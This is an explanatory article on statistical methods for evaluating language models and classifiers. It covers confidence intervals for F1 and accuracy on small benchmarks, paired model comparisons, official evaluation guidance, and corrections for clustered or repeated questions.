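### Why F1 has no ordinary denominator

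Researchers often combine precision and recall into one number, the F1 score, which is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The random sample of 2,000 texts has 264 true positives, 66 false positives and 36 false negatives, so F1 is 528/630, or 83.8%. Because each true positive counts twice, 630 is not a number of texts and F1 is not a share of any set of test cases. Anglin concludes that none of the usual binomial intervals applies.

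There is a way round this. Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, use a related ratio, F\* = TP/(TP + FP + FN), which counts each text once. It is the share of correct results among all texts that are positive, flagged or both. F1 follows directly from it:

F1 = 2F\* / (1 + F\*)

Because F1 always rises with F\*, a Wilson interval for F\* can be converted into one for F1. In the example, F\* is 264 of 366, or 72.1%, with an interval from 67.3% to 76.5%. Putting both ends into the formula gives an interval for F1 from 80.5% to 86.7%. The effective denominator is 366, which excludes the 1,634 texts that the model correctly left unflagged.

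Lam and colleagues tested a language model that looks for suggestions in posts on a software forum. Among 833 posts, it found 77 of the 87 suggestions and wrongly flagged 44 other posts, for an F1 of 74.0%. The converted Wilson interval, based on the 131 posts that were suggestions or were flagged as suggestions, runs from 66.9% to 80.1%.

Hsu, Liu and Shyr (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis*, offer another method, which sometimes gives much shorter intervals. They apply it to a Down's syndrome screening study of 15,841 pregnancies, 38 of them affected. Standard screening found 30 of the 38 and gave 854 false positives, so its F1 was 6.5%. Their interval runs from 5.4% to 7.7%, compared with 4.6% to 9.1% for the converted Wilson interval.

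The two methods make different assumptions about how the test would be repeated. Hsu and colleagues hold the number of positives fixed at 38. In a new random sample of pregnancies, that number would vary, and so would F1, because F1 depends on prevalence. The shorter interval suits a test set whose number of positives was fixed in advance. Researchers who label a random sample to estimate F1 for the whole corpus need the wider one.

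Planning a sample size is also harder for F1. Whittle and colleagues have no direct formula, so their software tries one sample size after another until the standard error is small enough. For the COVID-19 model, this gives 400 patients. They adapted their standard error from *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores* (Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021), which gives it for scores averaged over several classes. The adapted version keeps a term linking precision to specificity, which the F1 of a single class does not need. Without that term, the result is about 363 patients, which also follows from the variance given by Lam and colleagues. The published number is therefore about 10% too high, so a study that uses it would include more patients than it needs.

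### Bootstrapping F1, and one artificial case per cell

The bootstrap gives a confidence interval for F1 without a formula for the standard error. A computer draws n texts at random from the n labelled ones, putting each back after drawing it, so some texts appear several times and others not at all. It calculates F1 for this sample and repeats the process perhaps 2,000 times. The range of the middle 95% of the F1 values is the 95% confidence interval.

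A bootstrap interval fails when positives are rare, because the redrawn samples can only contain errors that are in the original sample. Suppose a model's true precision and recall are both 90% and a tenth of texts are positive. The model then gets 2% of texts wrong, and a sample of 30 texts has a 55% chance of containing no errors. If it contains none, every redrawn sample is perfect too, and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, as the Wald interval does. Coverage with 30 texts therefore cannot exceed about 45%. Even a sample of 100 texts has a 13% chance of containing no errors.

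Anglin proposes adding one artificial text to each of the four cells of the confusion matrix before redrawing. If a sample of 30 has 3 true positives, 27 true negatives and no errors, the computer draws from 4 true positives, 28 true negatives, 1 false positive and 1 false negative. Some of the redrawn samples now contain errors, and the interval runs from roughly 40% to 100%. This interval is wide, but three positive texts are too few to support a much narrower one.

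To test the repair, Anglin simulated populations in which 10% of texts were positive. Precision and recall each took six values from 50% to 95%, giving 36 combinations. Anglin drew 1,000 samples for each combination at each of many sample sizes from 30 to 500 texts, and calculated both kinds of bootstrap interval for each sample from 2,000 redraws. The plain bootstrap rarely reached 90% coverage with 30 to 100 texts, and was often still below 95% with 100 to 300. The repaired version's coverage was almost always about 95%. The repair also improves coverage for simple proportions such as recall.

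Large-sample formulas for F1 have a similar weakness. Takahashi and colleagues found that with fewer than 100 cases, their intervals for class-averaged F1 usually contained the true value less often than they should. In one scenario with 25 cases, the intervals contained it only 79% of the time. *Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening*, a paper on choosing articles for literature reviews, uses the formula from Takahashi and colleagues for F1 and the plain bootstrap for every other measure. Such intervals are reliable only for data sets with enough relevant articles.

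The artificial cases can also have too much influence. In a sample of 500 texts with a prevalence of 1%, only about five are positive. For a model with 90% precision and recall, adding one case to each cell would lower the F1 at the centre of the redraws from 90% to about 79%. Anglin's simulation of F1 covered only a prevalence of 10%, so it doesn't show how well the repair works for rarer statements.

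## A tool-use test of twenty questions: which interval to trust

Accuracy, unlike F1, is a proportion of a fixed number of test cases, so all the binomial intervals apply to it. Researchers who test language models still disagree about which interval to use, and on a small test a poor choice can be seriously misleading. Bowyer and colleagues illustrate this with a 20-question test from LangChain, which makes software for building AI agents. The model has 26 tools, each of which types one letter of the alphabet, and must use them to spell out strings of letters.

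Bowyer and colleagues calculated 95% intervals for the accuracy of older models such as GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The textbook Wald interval extends past 100% for some models and has zero width for others.

The Wald interval is absurd for eight of the 21 possible scores on a 20-question test. It has zero width at 0 and 20 correct answers, drops below 0% at 1 to 3, and passes 100% at 17 to 19.

| Correct answers | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
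|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 of 20 | 69.4–100.6% | 64.0–94.8% | 62.1–96.8% | 63.7–94.6% |
| 19 of 20 | 85.4–104.6% | 76.4–99.1% | 75.1–99.9% | 76.2–98.8% |
| 20 of 20 | 100–100% | 83.9–100% | 83.2–100% | 83.9–99.9% |

Cutting the Wald interval off at 100% would remove the impossible values but leave the lower end wrong. For 19 correct answers, the lower end is 85.4%, about nine points higher than in the other three intervals. Those three differ from one another by about two points at most, which is small compared with their widths of 16 to 35 points.

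### Why the tests are so small

Writing a hard question and checking its answer takes an expert's time. CUAD, a test of how well models understand legal contracts, has 510 contracts that law students annotated and experienced attorneys reviewed. Bowyer and colleagues cite an estimate that it cost about $2 million, or roughly $3,900 per contract. Halving the width of the intervals around CUAD scores would take four times as many contracts, which would cost another $6 million at the same price per contract.

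FrontierMath, which more than 60 mathematicians helped to write, has around 300 problems in 23 categories, and some categories have fewer than three. MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, consists of 75 Kaggle competitions. Older benchmarks with thousands of questions cost less per question, but many models now score too high on them for the results to distinguish the models well. Developers also often split the large benchmarks into sub-tasks, so each sub-task's result is based on a small number of questions.

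### 80,000 simulated tests

Measuring an interval's coverage requires knowing the true accuracy, so Bowyer and colleagues used simulations. They drew 100 true accuracies at random, with every value from 0% to 100% equally likely. For each one they generated 200 tests each of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, for a total of 80,000 tests. They calculated each kind of interval at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and counted how often it contained the true accuracy. Repeating the simulation five times showed that the coverage figures were accurate to about a tenth of a percentage point.

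With 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval contained the true accuracy in 92.5% of tests, below its stated coverage of 95%. The bootstrap interval's coverage was also too low, and both intervals were wider than necessary for the coverage they achieved. The Wilson interval and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior had coverage close to the stated level at all four test sizes, while the Clopper–Pearson interval had higher coverage than stated.

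Most of the Wald interval's shortfall comes from perfect scores and zeros. If all true accuracies are equally likely, so are all possible scores, and the probability of getting every question right or every question wrong on a test of n questions is 2/(n + 1). That is 50% for 3 questions, 18% for 10, 6% for 30 and 2% for 100. In these cases, the Wald interval has zero width and misses the true value. At n = 100, such scores account for about three-quarters of the gap between 92.5% and 95% coverage.

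So the 92.5% depends on how many very good and very bad models the simulation includes. For a model with a true accuracy of 70%, a perfect score on 100 questions is practically impossible, and the Wald interval's coverage is close to 95%.

### Coverage at fixed accuracies

Anglin avoided this averaging by fixing the true value at six levels from 50% to 95% and varying the number of cases from 10 to 250. With fewer than 50 cases, the Wald interval's coverage was often around 92.5% even at true values of 50% to 70%. At higher true values, its coverage was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or less. Coverage for the Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and Agresti–Coull intervals stayed near or above 95%.

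Anglin also found that the Wald interval's coverage changes erratically with the number of cases, and the binomial formula shows how abrupt the changes can be. For a model with a true accuracy of 95%, the interval covers the true value 94.7% of the time on a test of 58 questions, but only 79.8% of the time on a test of 59. With 57 of 58 correct, the interval starts at 94.93% and includes 95%, but with 58 of 59 correct, it starts at 95.01% and misses it. Such a model often makes exactly one mistake, so missing the true value in that case lowers coverage by 15 points.

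*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes similar simulations, used to choose the default methods for evalstats, a free software package for analysing AI tests. The simulations covered 12 true accuracies from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 simulated tests for each combination of accuracy and test size. Arawjo also drew small samples from real models' results on large benchmarks and treated the score on the full benchmark as the truth. The table shows how often each 95% interval contained the true value.

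| Interval | n = 15 | n = 30 | n = 50 | n = 100 | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 91.3% | 16.6% |
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 91.4% | 16.6% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 94.6% | 90.8% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 96.7% | 94.4% | 95.2% | 94.7% | 81.0% |
| Wald, real results | 84.9% | 90.7% | 92.9% | 94.9% | – |
| Wilson, real results | 96.1% | 95.6% | 95.8% | 96.2% | – |

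The Wald interval did better on the real results than on the simulated ones. Seven of the 12 simulated accuracies are at most 10% or at least 90%, where this interval is weakest. At the extreme, a model with a true accuracy of 98% gets ten out of ten right in 82% of tests, and the Wald interval then shrinks to a single point at 100%.

Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong scores and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 questions. The package reports no statistics below n = 15. Arawjo says the simulations only loosely support this cutoff, which was chosen because with so few questions it is hard to limit false alarms and still detect real differences. However, the Wilson interval still works at those sizes. For 14 questions it is at most 46 percentage points wide, and a reader could learn more from that than from no interval.

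### Guaranteed coverage or shorter intervals

The Clopper–Pearson interval has to be wider to guarantee its coverage. In 1998, Agresti and Coull argued against using it, because an interval with 95% coverage in the worst case has more than 95% coverage in nearly all other cases. They preferred an interval whose coverage is close to 95% on average, even if it sometimes falls a little below.

A test of 20 questions shows why no method can hit 95% exactly. Suppose the true accuracy is 95%. The Wilson interval contains it after a score of 18, 19 or 20, and those scores occur in 92% of tests. The Clopper–Pearson interval also contains it after a score of 17, which raises the coverage to 98%. There is no score between 17 and 18 that would bring the coverage to 95%, so a method has to err on one side or the other. (The Wald interval, which misses after every perfect score, covers 64%.)

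In Arawjo's simulations, Clopper–Pearson intervals covered the true value 97.6% of the time and were about 10% wider than Wilson intervals. Narrowing them to the width of Wilson intervals would take about a fifth more questions. Bowyer and colleagues call Clopper–Pearson overly conservative and recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. Anglin considers Wilson, Agresti–Coull and Clopper–Pearson all reasonable.

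The better choice depends on how serious it would be for the interval to miss the true accuracy. For someone who compares dozens of models over a year, intervals that are right about 95% of the time overall work well. A regulator who has to decide from a single test whether a model meets a safety threshold has a better reason to accept a wider interval in exchange for guaranteed coverage.

### Bayesian or frequentist

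For a single accuracy, this dispute hardly changes the interval. After 19 correct answers out of 20, the Wilson and Bayesian intervals differ by at most 0.3 percentage points at each end. The two sides disagree more about what an interval should mean and whether the analyst should have to choose a prior.

Bowyer and colleagues favour Bayesian intervals partly because the same approach extends to problems with no simple formula. It also lets people calculate what they usually want to know, which is how likely it is that one model is better than another. If one model gets 17 of 20 questions right and another gets 11, the probability that the first is truly more accurate is about 98%, assuming uniform priors and independent results. A frequentist analysis cannot give such a probability because it treats the true accuracies as fixed.

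They chose the uniform prior so that the test results, not the analyst's expectations, determine the interval. A prior based on existing knowledge about a model could give shorter intervals, but only if that knowledge is right, and a developer could choose a prior that makes the model look better.

Even a uniform prior is a choice, and it gave the Bayesian method an advantage in Bowyer and colleagues' main simulation. They drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes, which guarantees average coverage of 95%. They therefore also simulated sets of models that mostly do well or mostly do badly, while keeping the uniform prior. The Bayesian interval's coverage was generally no worse than the Wald interval's and often better, which is reassuring but weaker than showing that it stays at 95%.

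The 81% coverage in Arawjo's table shows that the Bayesian interval can fail when true accuracy is very high. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 98% and it makes one mistake in ten questions. The Bayesian interval runs from 58.7% to 97.7% and misses the true value, because the uniform prior gives middling accuracies as much weight as very high ones. A model this accurate makes at least one mistake in 18% of ten-question tests. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), gives more weight to accuracies near 0% and 100%, and its worst coverage in the simulations was 89%. Its intervals were also slightly narrower than Wilson's on average. Arawjo still chose Wilson so that the package would be consistently frequentist.

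Arawjo's other reasons for a frequentist package are practical. Users may find it hard to specify priors, some Bayesian methods need heavy computation, and many reviewers expect p-values. Bowyer and colleagues respond that the Bayesian computation is negligible compared with running the language models. Arawjo does not reject Bayesian methods on principle, and evalstats uses one to compare ratings on a five-point scale.

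### How large is large enough?

Some researchers see no need for alternatives to the Wald interval when a test has thousands of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works well at that size. On the 6,690 questions of the maintenance benchmark, the Wald and Wilson formulas both give Claude Opus 4.6 an interval of plus or minus 1.00 percentage points. Arawjo's real results suggest that the Wald interval can be adequate even at 100 questions, if the models' accuracies are not close to 0% or 100%.

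Bowyer and colleagues reply that the alternatives are just as easy to calculate, perform no worse on large tests and perform much better on small ones. A user who always chooses the alternatives never has to decide whether a test is large enough for the Wald interval. That decision is harder than it looks, and Bowyer and colleagues deliberately don't specify how many questions would make the Wald interval safe.

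When a model with a true accuracy of 99% takes a test of 300 questions, the Wald interval covers the true value only about 80% of the time. Coverage is the same for a model with a true accuracy of 95% on 59 questions, and in both cases the expected number of mistakes is about three. The reliability of the Wald interval therefore depends more on the number of mistakes (or of correct answers, if those are rarer) than on the number of questions. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, so a benchmark that was once large enough for the Wald interval can become too small even if the number of questions stays the same.

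### Two models, the same twenty questions

Developers usually run competing models on the same questions. Suppose model A gets 17 of 20 right and model B gets 11. Their Wilson intervals, 64.0–94.8% and 34.2–74.2%, overlap by about ten points. The same two scores can be stronger or weaker evidence for A, depending on which questions each model got right.

| | B beats A on no question | B beats A on two questions |
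|---|---|---|
| Both right | 11 | 9 |
| Only A right | 6 | 8 |
| Only B right | 0 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 1 |
| p-value, exact test | 3.1% | 10.9% |
| p-value, mid-p version | 1.6% | 6.5% |
| 95% interval for A's lead | 5 to 50 points | −1 to 56 points |

Only the questions on which the models differ help to show which one is better. A question that both get right, or both get wrong, adds the same amount to each score. If b is the number of questions that only A gets right and c the number that only B gets right, then

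A's lead = (b − c)/n

If the two models were equally good, each question on which they differ would be like a fair coin toss. In the first column, all six tosses favour A. The chance of all six going the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3.1%. In the second column, eight of ten favour A, and the chance of a split at least that uneven is 10.9%. This method is called McNemar's exact test. By the usual 5% standard, only the first result is evidence that A is better, although the scores are 17 and 11 in both columns.

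The questions on which the models agree still matter for the size of the lead, because they count in n. The variance of the lead is

[(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²]/n

When b − c is fixed, the variance grows with the number of questions on which the models disagree. They disagree on ten questions in the second column instead of six, so the interval is wider. Pairing usually narrows the interval because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, which keeps disagreements low.

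The intervals in the table use Bonett and Price's method, which adds one question to b and one to c, and so two to n, before applying the normal approximation. The extra questions work like the two successes and two failures added in the Agresti–Coull interval, and they keep the interval from shrinking to a point when the models agree on every question.

The exact test also can't detect a difference when the models disagree on too few questions. With only five disagreements, the smallest possible p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%, so the difference between two strong models that disagree on five of 20 questions can never reach the 5% standard. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed result, which lowers that minimum to 3.1%. Arawjo recommends the mid-p version over the slightly more powerful Wilcoxon signed-rank test because its results agree more often with the Bonett–Price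 interval and because the Wilcoxon test is not meant for right-or-wrong scores. In the simulations, the mid-p version detected real differences in 33% of comparisons, against 28% for the exact test. Both had average false-alarm rates well below 5%.

### Where the Bayesian comparison deteriorates

Bowyer and colleagues describe a Bayesian method for paired results in which the unknowns are the two models' true accuracies and the correlation between their answers. A computer draws 10,000 combinations of these values at random from the prior and weights each by how well it fits the observed answers. On small tests, the method's intervals had much better coverage than those from the normal approximation or the bootstrap, but the comparison did not include the Bonett–Price interval.

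Arawjo's did, for tests of up to 100 questions.

| Paired method | Average coverage | Worst coverage | False alarms | Real differences detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonett–Price | 97.9% | 91.7% | 1.2% | 20.4% |
| Bayesian | 97.4% | 89.0% | 2.3% | 24.4% |
| Bootstrap | 78.1% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 25.6% |

Arawjo prefers Bonett–Price because it does better in the worst case, raises fewer false alarms and runs faster. The choice is less clear than this suggests, because both Bonett–Price and the Bayesian method raise far fewer false alarms than the permitted 5%, and the Bayesian method detects more of the real differences. The bootstrap detects slightly more than either, but its intervals often don't contain the true difference.

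Arawjo also reports that the Bayesian method deteriorates beyond about 125 questions. This is probably because fewer combinations fit the answers well as a test grows, so most of the computer's 10,000 random draws receive almost no weight and the interval depends on a small number of them. If sampling is the cause, the problem is in the computation rather than in Bayesian reasoning, and more draws or a better sampling method would fix it. The claim that the alternatives perform no worse on large tests holds for single accuracies but not for this method as published.

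### Overlapping error bars in official guidance

The Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body, proposes that almost all evaluations should include confidence intervals. Its *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. The institute does not name its method, but those are the Wilson limits. The Wald interval would run from 76% to 90%.

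The institute then compares this model with one that scores 87. Because the intervals overlap, it suggests there may be no statistical reason to believe the second model is better. That conclusion is right for these scores. Even if the second model correctly answered every question that the first did, plus four more, the exact test would give a p-value of 12.5%.

Requiring that the intervals not overlap is generally too strict, though. Two intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the scores are 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors apart. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √2 times that of one score, so a gap of 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 standard errors is already significant. Pairing can reduce the required gap further. If the second model had scored 90, its Wilson interval would start at 82.6% and overlap the first model's by more than six points. But if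 it had answered the first model's 83 questions correctly and seven more, the p-value would be 1.6%. Evaluators therefore need to publish the result for each question, or at least b and c, because readers can't calculate them from the two scores.

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and invited comments until the end of March. The draft describes its practices as voluntary and preliminary, and one of its three main parts covers analysing and reporting results. According to Arawjo, the draft and the Canadian guidance both call for confidence intervals but do not recommend methods for small tests.

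NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common analyses can confuse different notions of performance. A model that got 19 of LangChain's 20 questions right was exactly 95% accurate on that run, so that figure needs no interval. The interval from 76.4% to 99.1% is for the model's accuracy on similar questions it has not seen, as the Canadian institute also explains. To estimate this broader accuracy, NIST tested 22 models on three benchmarks and fitted statistical models that also estimate how difficult each question is.

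NAAIMES is an international network of government bodies that includes both countries. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators planning a test to use a power analysis to judge whether a benchmark has enough questions, and to balance statistical power against cost. It does not cover how to interpret results.

Most published work doesn't include even an interval. In a 2025 review that Arawjo cites, Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of more than 400 papers presenting benchmarks reported any statistics.

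## Maths and software problems that share a source

A Wilson interval is reliable on a small test only if the questions are independent. In many benchmarks they are not, because developers write several questions from one source, such as a text passage, a template or a software project. As with the blood cells from the same batch, 100 related questions provide less information about accuracy than 100 unrelated ones.

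*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the loss on two language-model benchmarks. GSM-Symbolic turns school maths problems into templates and generates many variants of each, for example by changing the names and numbers. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 Python repositories, each holding the code of one software project.

### The design effect

Suppose a test has R sources with m questions each, so n = Rm. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance in scores that lies between sources:

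ρ = variance between sources / (variance between sources + variance within sources)

If ρ is 0, questions from the same source are no more alike than any others. If ρ is 1, a model gets either all or none of a source's questions right.

ρ is also the correlation between two questions from the same source, which gives the variance of the average score. Let σ² be the variance of the score on one question. Each of the n questions adds σ² to the variance of the total, plus ρσ² for each of the m − 1 other questions from its source. Dividing this variance by n² gives

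variance of the average = (1/n²) · [nσ² + n(m − 1)ρσ²] = (σ²/n) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect, a term from survey statistics. Dividing n by it gives the effective number of cases, the number of independent questions that would give an equally precise score:

effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For GSM-Symbolic, Qiu estimates ρ at 0.74. A test with 10 variants of each of 10 templates then has a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.66, so its 100 problems give as much information as 100/7.66 ≈ 13 independent ones. The standard error is √7.66 = 2.77 times as large as it would be for 100 independent problems.

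Adding variants of each template hardly helps. As m grows, the effective number of problems approaches R/ρ, which is 13.5 for 10 templates, so even a million variants would give less information than 14 independent problems. Doubling the number of templates doubles this limit.

The formula also reproduces the low estimate for the maintenance benchmark. With about 44 questions per rule and a ρ of 0.9, its 5,180 questions are equivalent to about 130 independent ones. The benchmark's actual intervals correspond to a ρ of only about 0.23.

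### One hundred problems from ten templates

Qiu had a small open model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, attempt 5,000 problems from 250 templates, 64 times each. For each test design, Qiu then drew 1,000 tests of 100 problems from this pool and compared their scores with the score on the whole pool. Every test had the same mix of three difficulty levels and used 16 of the attempts at each problem.

| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of the ordinary 95% interval |
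|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 points | 51% |

The ordinary interval extends just under 7 points either way in every design, because its formula doesn't account for where the problems came from. That is about 2.6 standard deviations with 100 templates but about 0.7 with 10, and 95% coverage requires 1.96. Two equally good models tested on separate draws from 10 templates could easily score 10 points apart.

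Developers would like to know the loss before they run a test. Qiu estimated ρ from templates based on 15 of the benchmark's 100 original questions, and checked the predictions on templates from the other 85. The simple formula predicted that the standard deviation would be 2.77 times as large with 10 templates as with 100, but the measured ratio was 3.52. A more detailed formula that accounts for the limited number of templates in the pool predicted 3.49. These figures are medians over 20 ways of choosing the 15 questions. Individual predictions ranged from 13% too low to 16% too high. With only six pilot questions, they ranged from about 38% too low to about 20% too high.

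Pilot results can also be used to correct the interval afterwards. Multiplying the ordinary interval's width by the square root of the design effect raised coverage to between 93% and 98% in the designs with several variants per template.

### Forty tasks from a few repositories

Tasks from the same repository have much less in common than variants of the same template. Qiu found a median ρ of 0.034 in public results from 129 AI systems on SWE-bench Verified. For tests of 40 tasks drawn at random from all 500, the standard deviation was 7.1 points. The next table compares this with the standard deviation for tests of 40 tasks from a few repositories.

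| Repositories × tasks | Predicted ratio | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 5 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 4 × 10 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| 2 × 20 | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| 1 × 40 | 1.24 | 1.16 |

Forty tasks from two repositories give about as much information as 26 random tasks. This loss is much smaller than in the maths test, but a low correlation can still matter when many tasks share a source. By the simple formula, a ρ of 0.034 gives a design effect of 2.3 for 40 tasks from one repository.

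The predictions for a test of the other 119 systems came from the results of 10 randomly chosen systems, and results from only three worked nearly as well. Planning a test therefore takes almost no extra work when a benchmark's results are public. But the predictions are for a typical system, and ρ ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across most of the 129 systems.

Much of the similarity within a repository arises because some repositories have harder tasks than others. After Qiu adjusted for difficulty, the median ρ fell to 0.012. Choosing repositories with equal probability also lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points, since small repositories then count for more than their share of the 500 tasks. Reweighting the tasks by difficulty removed most of this bias and reduced the standard deviation to about 5.5 points in every design.

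### Where the correction fails

The correction works less well for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts at a problem succeeds. On GSM-Symbolic, the widened intervals contained the true pass@16 only 85% of the time with 20 templates and 76% with 10. The pilot's estimates of ρ for this measure ranged from 0.00 to 0.61, depending on which 15 questions it included. A pilot of 24 questions raised those figures to 88% and 82%. Qiu suspects that the small pilot is part of the cause, and that the simple formula may also leave out something that matters more for pass@16.

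Predictions also become unreliable when a test draws on very few sources. For tests of 40 tasks from one repository, they ranged from 9% too low to 42% too high. Only three repositories have at least 40 tasks, and one has just 44, so a 40-task test uses nearly all of that repository. The widened intervals still had 94% to 95% coverage in the two most concentrated software designs. In the one-repository design, the predictions were usually too high, which helped coverage.

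The formula's good predictions do not show that shared sources cause the extra variance. Qiu also grouped the problems of MATH-500, a benchmark of competition maths, into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. When each test took all the problems from 12 of these groups, the formula predicted a ratio of 3.14 and the measured ratio was 2.87. When every test had the same mix of subjects and difficulty, the ordinary interval had 99% coverage. The extra variance came from changes in the mix, which a tester can prevent by fixing the mix in advance.

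### Clustered standard errors

Testers without a pilot can estimate the effect of shared sources from the test itself. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposed doing this for language-model tests with clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. A cluster is a group of related questions. For each cluster c, one subtracts the overall average from every question's score and adds up the differences to get a total, D_c. Miller's formula then amounts to

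clustered standard error = (1/n) · √(Σ D_c²)

If the questions in a cluster are unrelated, the positive and negative differences mostly cancel and D_c stays small, but the differences add up if a model tends to do well or badly on the whole cluster.

Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last two columns of the table follow from the ratio of the two standard errors, with the average cluster size as m.

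| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered / ordinary standard error | Implied ρ | Effective n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | 0.54 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | 0.09 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM (maths in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 | 0.28 | about 710 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives a less precise score. Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters, or groups of related questions, alongside the number of questions. Some researchers now use the interval adjusted for clustering as their main one. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of automated code checking, calculates its intervals by resampling whole problems, because the same problems recur in several batches. It gives Wilson intervals only for comparison.

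The method is unreliable with few clusters, because it estimates the variation between clusters only from those in the test. With a single cluster, D_c is the sum of all differences from the average, which is always zero, so the standard error is zero. With two clusters of equal size, the standard error depends only on the difference between their averages. If those averages are normally distributed, an interval of ±1.96 clustered standard errors contains the true value only about 60% of the time.

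Resampling whole clusters has the same weakness. When Qiu resampled the repositories in the software tests, coverage was 91% with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and 0% with one. Coverage was 53% with two repositories because the interval runs from the lower repository's score to the higher one's, and the true value lies between two random scores about half the time. Bowyer and colleagues also found that clustered standard errors gave too little coverage on small tests, while a Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each cluster did well.

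### Several texts per person

In psychology, the clusters are often people. A classifier may be more accurate on one therapist's way of speaking than on another's, so 30 remarks by one therapist are not 30 independent cases. Anglin simulated 2,000 people with 60 texts each and a classifier whose accuracy averaged 90% but varied from person to person, which gave a ρ of about 0.11. Each simulated test included 5 to 50 people, with an average of either 3 or 30 texts per person.

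With 30 texts per person, intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true accuracy only about 65% of the time. The design effect was 1 + 29 × 0.11, or about 4.2, so the intervals were about half as wide as they should have been.

Replacing n with the effective n in the Wilson or Agresti–Coull formula fixes most of the problem, but the estimate of ρ is itself uncertain when there are few people. Anglin therefore shrinks the effective n further, by a factor that depends on the number of people, G:

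adjusted n = effective n × (1.96/t)²

Here t is the value from the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom that replaces 1.96 when the variance is estimated from G groups. It is 2.78 for 5 people, which halves the effective n, and 2.09 for 20 people, which reduces the effective n by 12%. In the simulation with 20 people and about 30 texts each, coverage of the Agresti–Coull interval was 93.0% with the effective n alone and 94.7% with the second adjustment.

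Researchers who can label 400 texts should therefore take them from many people. With an accuracy of 90% and a ρ of 0.1, the 95% interval extends 4.3 points either way with 10 texts from each of 40 people, but 9.3 points with 50 texts from each of 8 people.

The adjustment is necessary because the researchers choose people first and then take several texts from each. When Anglin instead drew 1,200 texts at random from the whole simulated population, ordinary intervals had about 95% coverage, even though some texts came from the same person. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017), a paper on statistics for economists, gives the general rule that researchers should not adjust if neither the sampling nor the assignment of treatments is done by cluster, even if adjusting would change the standard errors.

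### Repeated attempts at the same question

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem once and fail the next time. Many testers therefore run every question several times. The repeated attempts form a cluster too, with the question as their source. If a model makes K attempts at each of n questions, then

variance of the score = (1/n) · [variance between questions + (variance between attempts)/K]

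As with repeated cross-validation, more attempts reduce only the second term, and only more questions reduce the effect of the first.

Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of success on a question is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the variance between attempts at the same question is 1/6. Two attempts per question cut the total variance by a third, and four cut it by half. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds.

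On real coding problems, the gain from repeated attempts can be much smaller. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. On average, a model's five attempts all succeeded or all failed on 80% of the problems. The median ρ between attempts at the same problem was 0.744, so 495 attempts gave only as much information as about 124 independent ones. Even unlimited attempts at the 99 problems would give only as much information as single attempts at 99/0.744, or 133, problems. Compared with one attempt per problem, unlimited attempts would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the model whose answers varied most.

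These figures depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Zhou and colleagues used a low setting of 0.3, and repeated attempts would probably help more at a higher one. Lowering the temperature to get a steadier score is not a solution. In Miller's example, a temperature of zero turns every chance of success above 50% into certain success and every chance below 50% into certain failure. The variance between attempts disappears, but the variance between questions triples to 1/4, the same as the total variance for a single attempt before the change.

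When new problems are expensive to write, repeating attempts at existing ones can still be worth the money. Zhou and colleagues calculate that, on their benchmark, extra attempts begin to pay off when a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as one attempt, and that five attempts per problem are best when it costs about 88 times as much.

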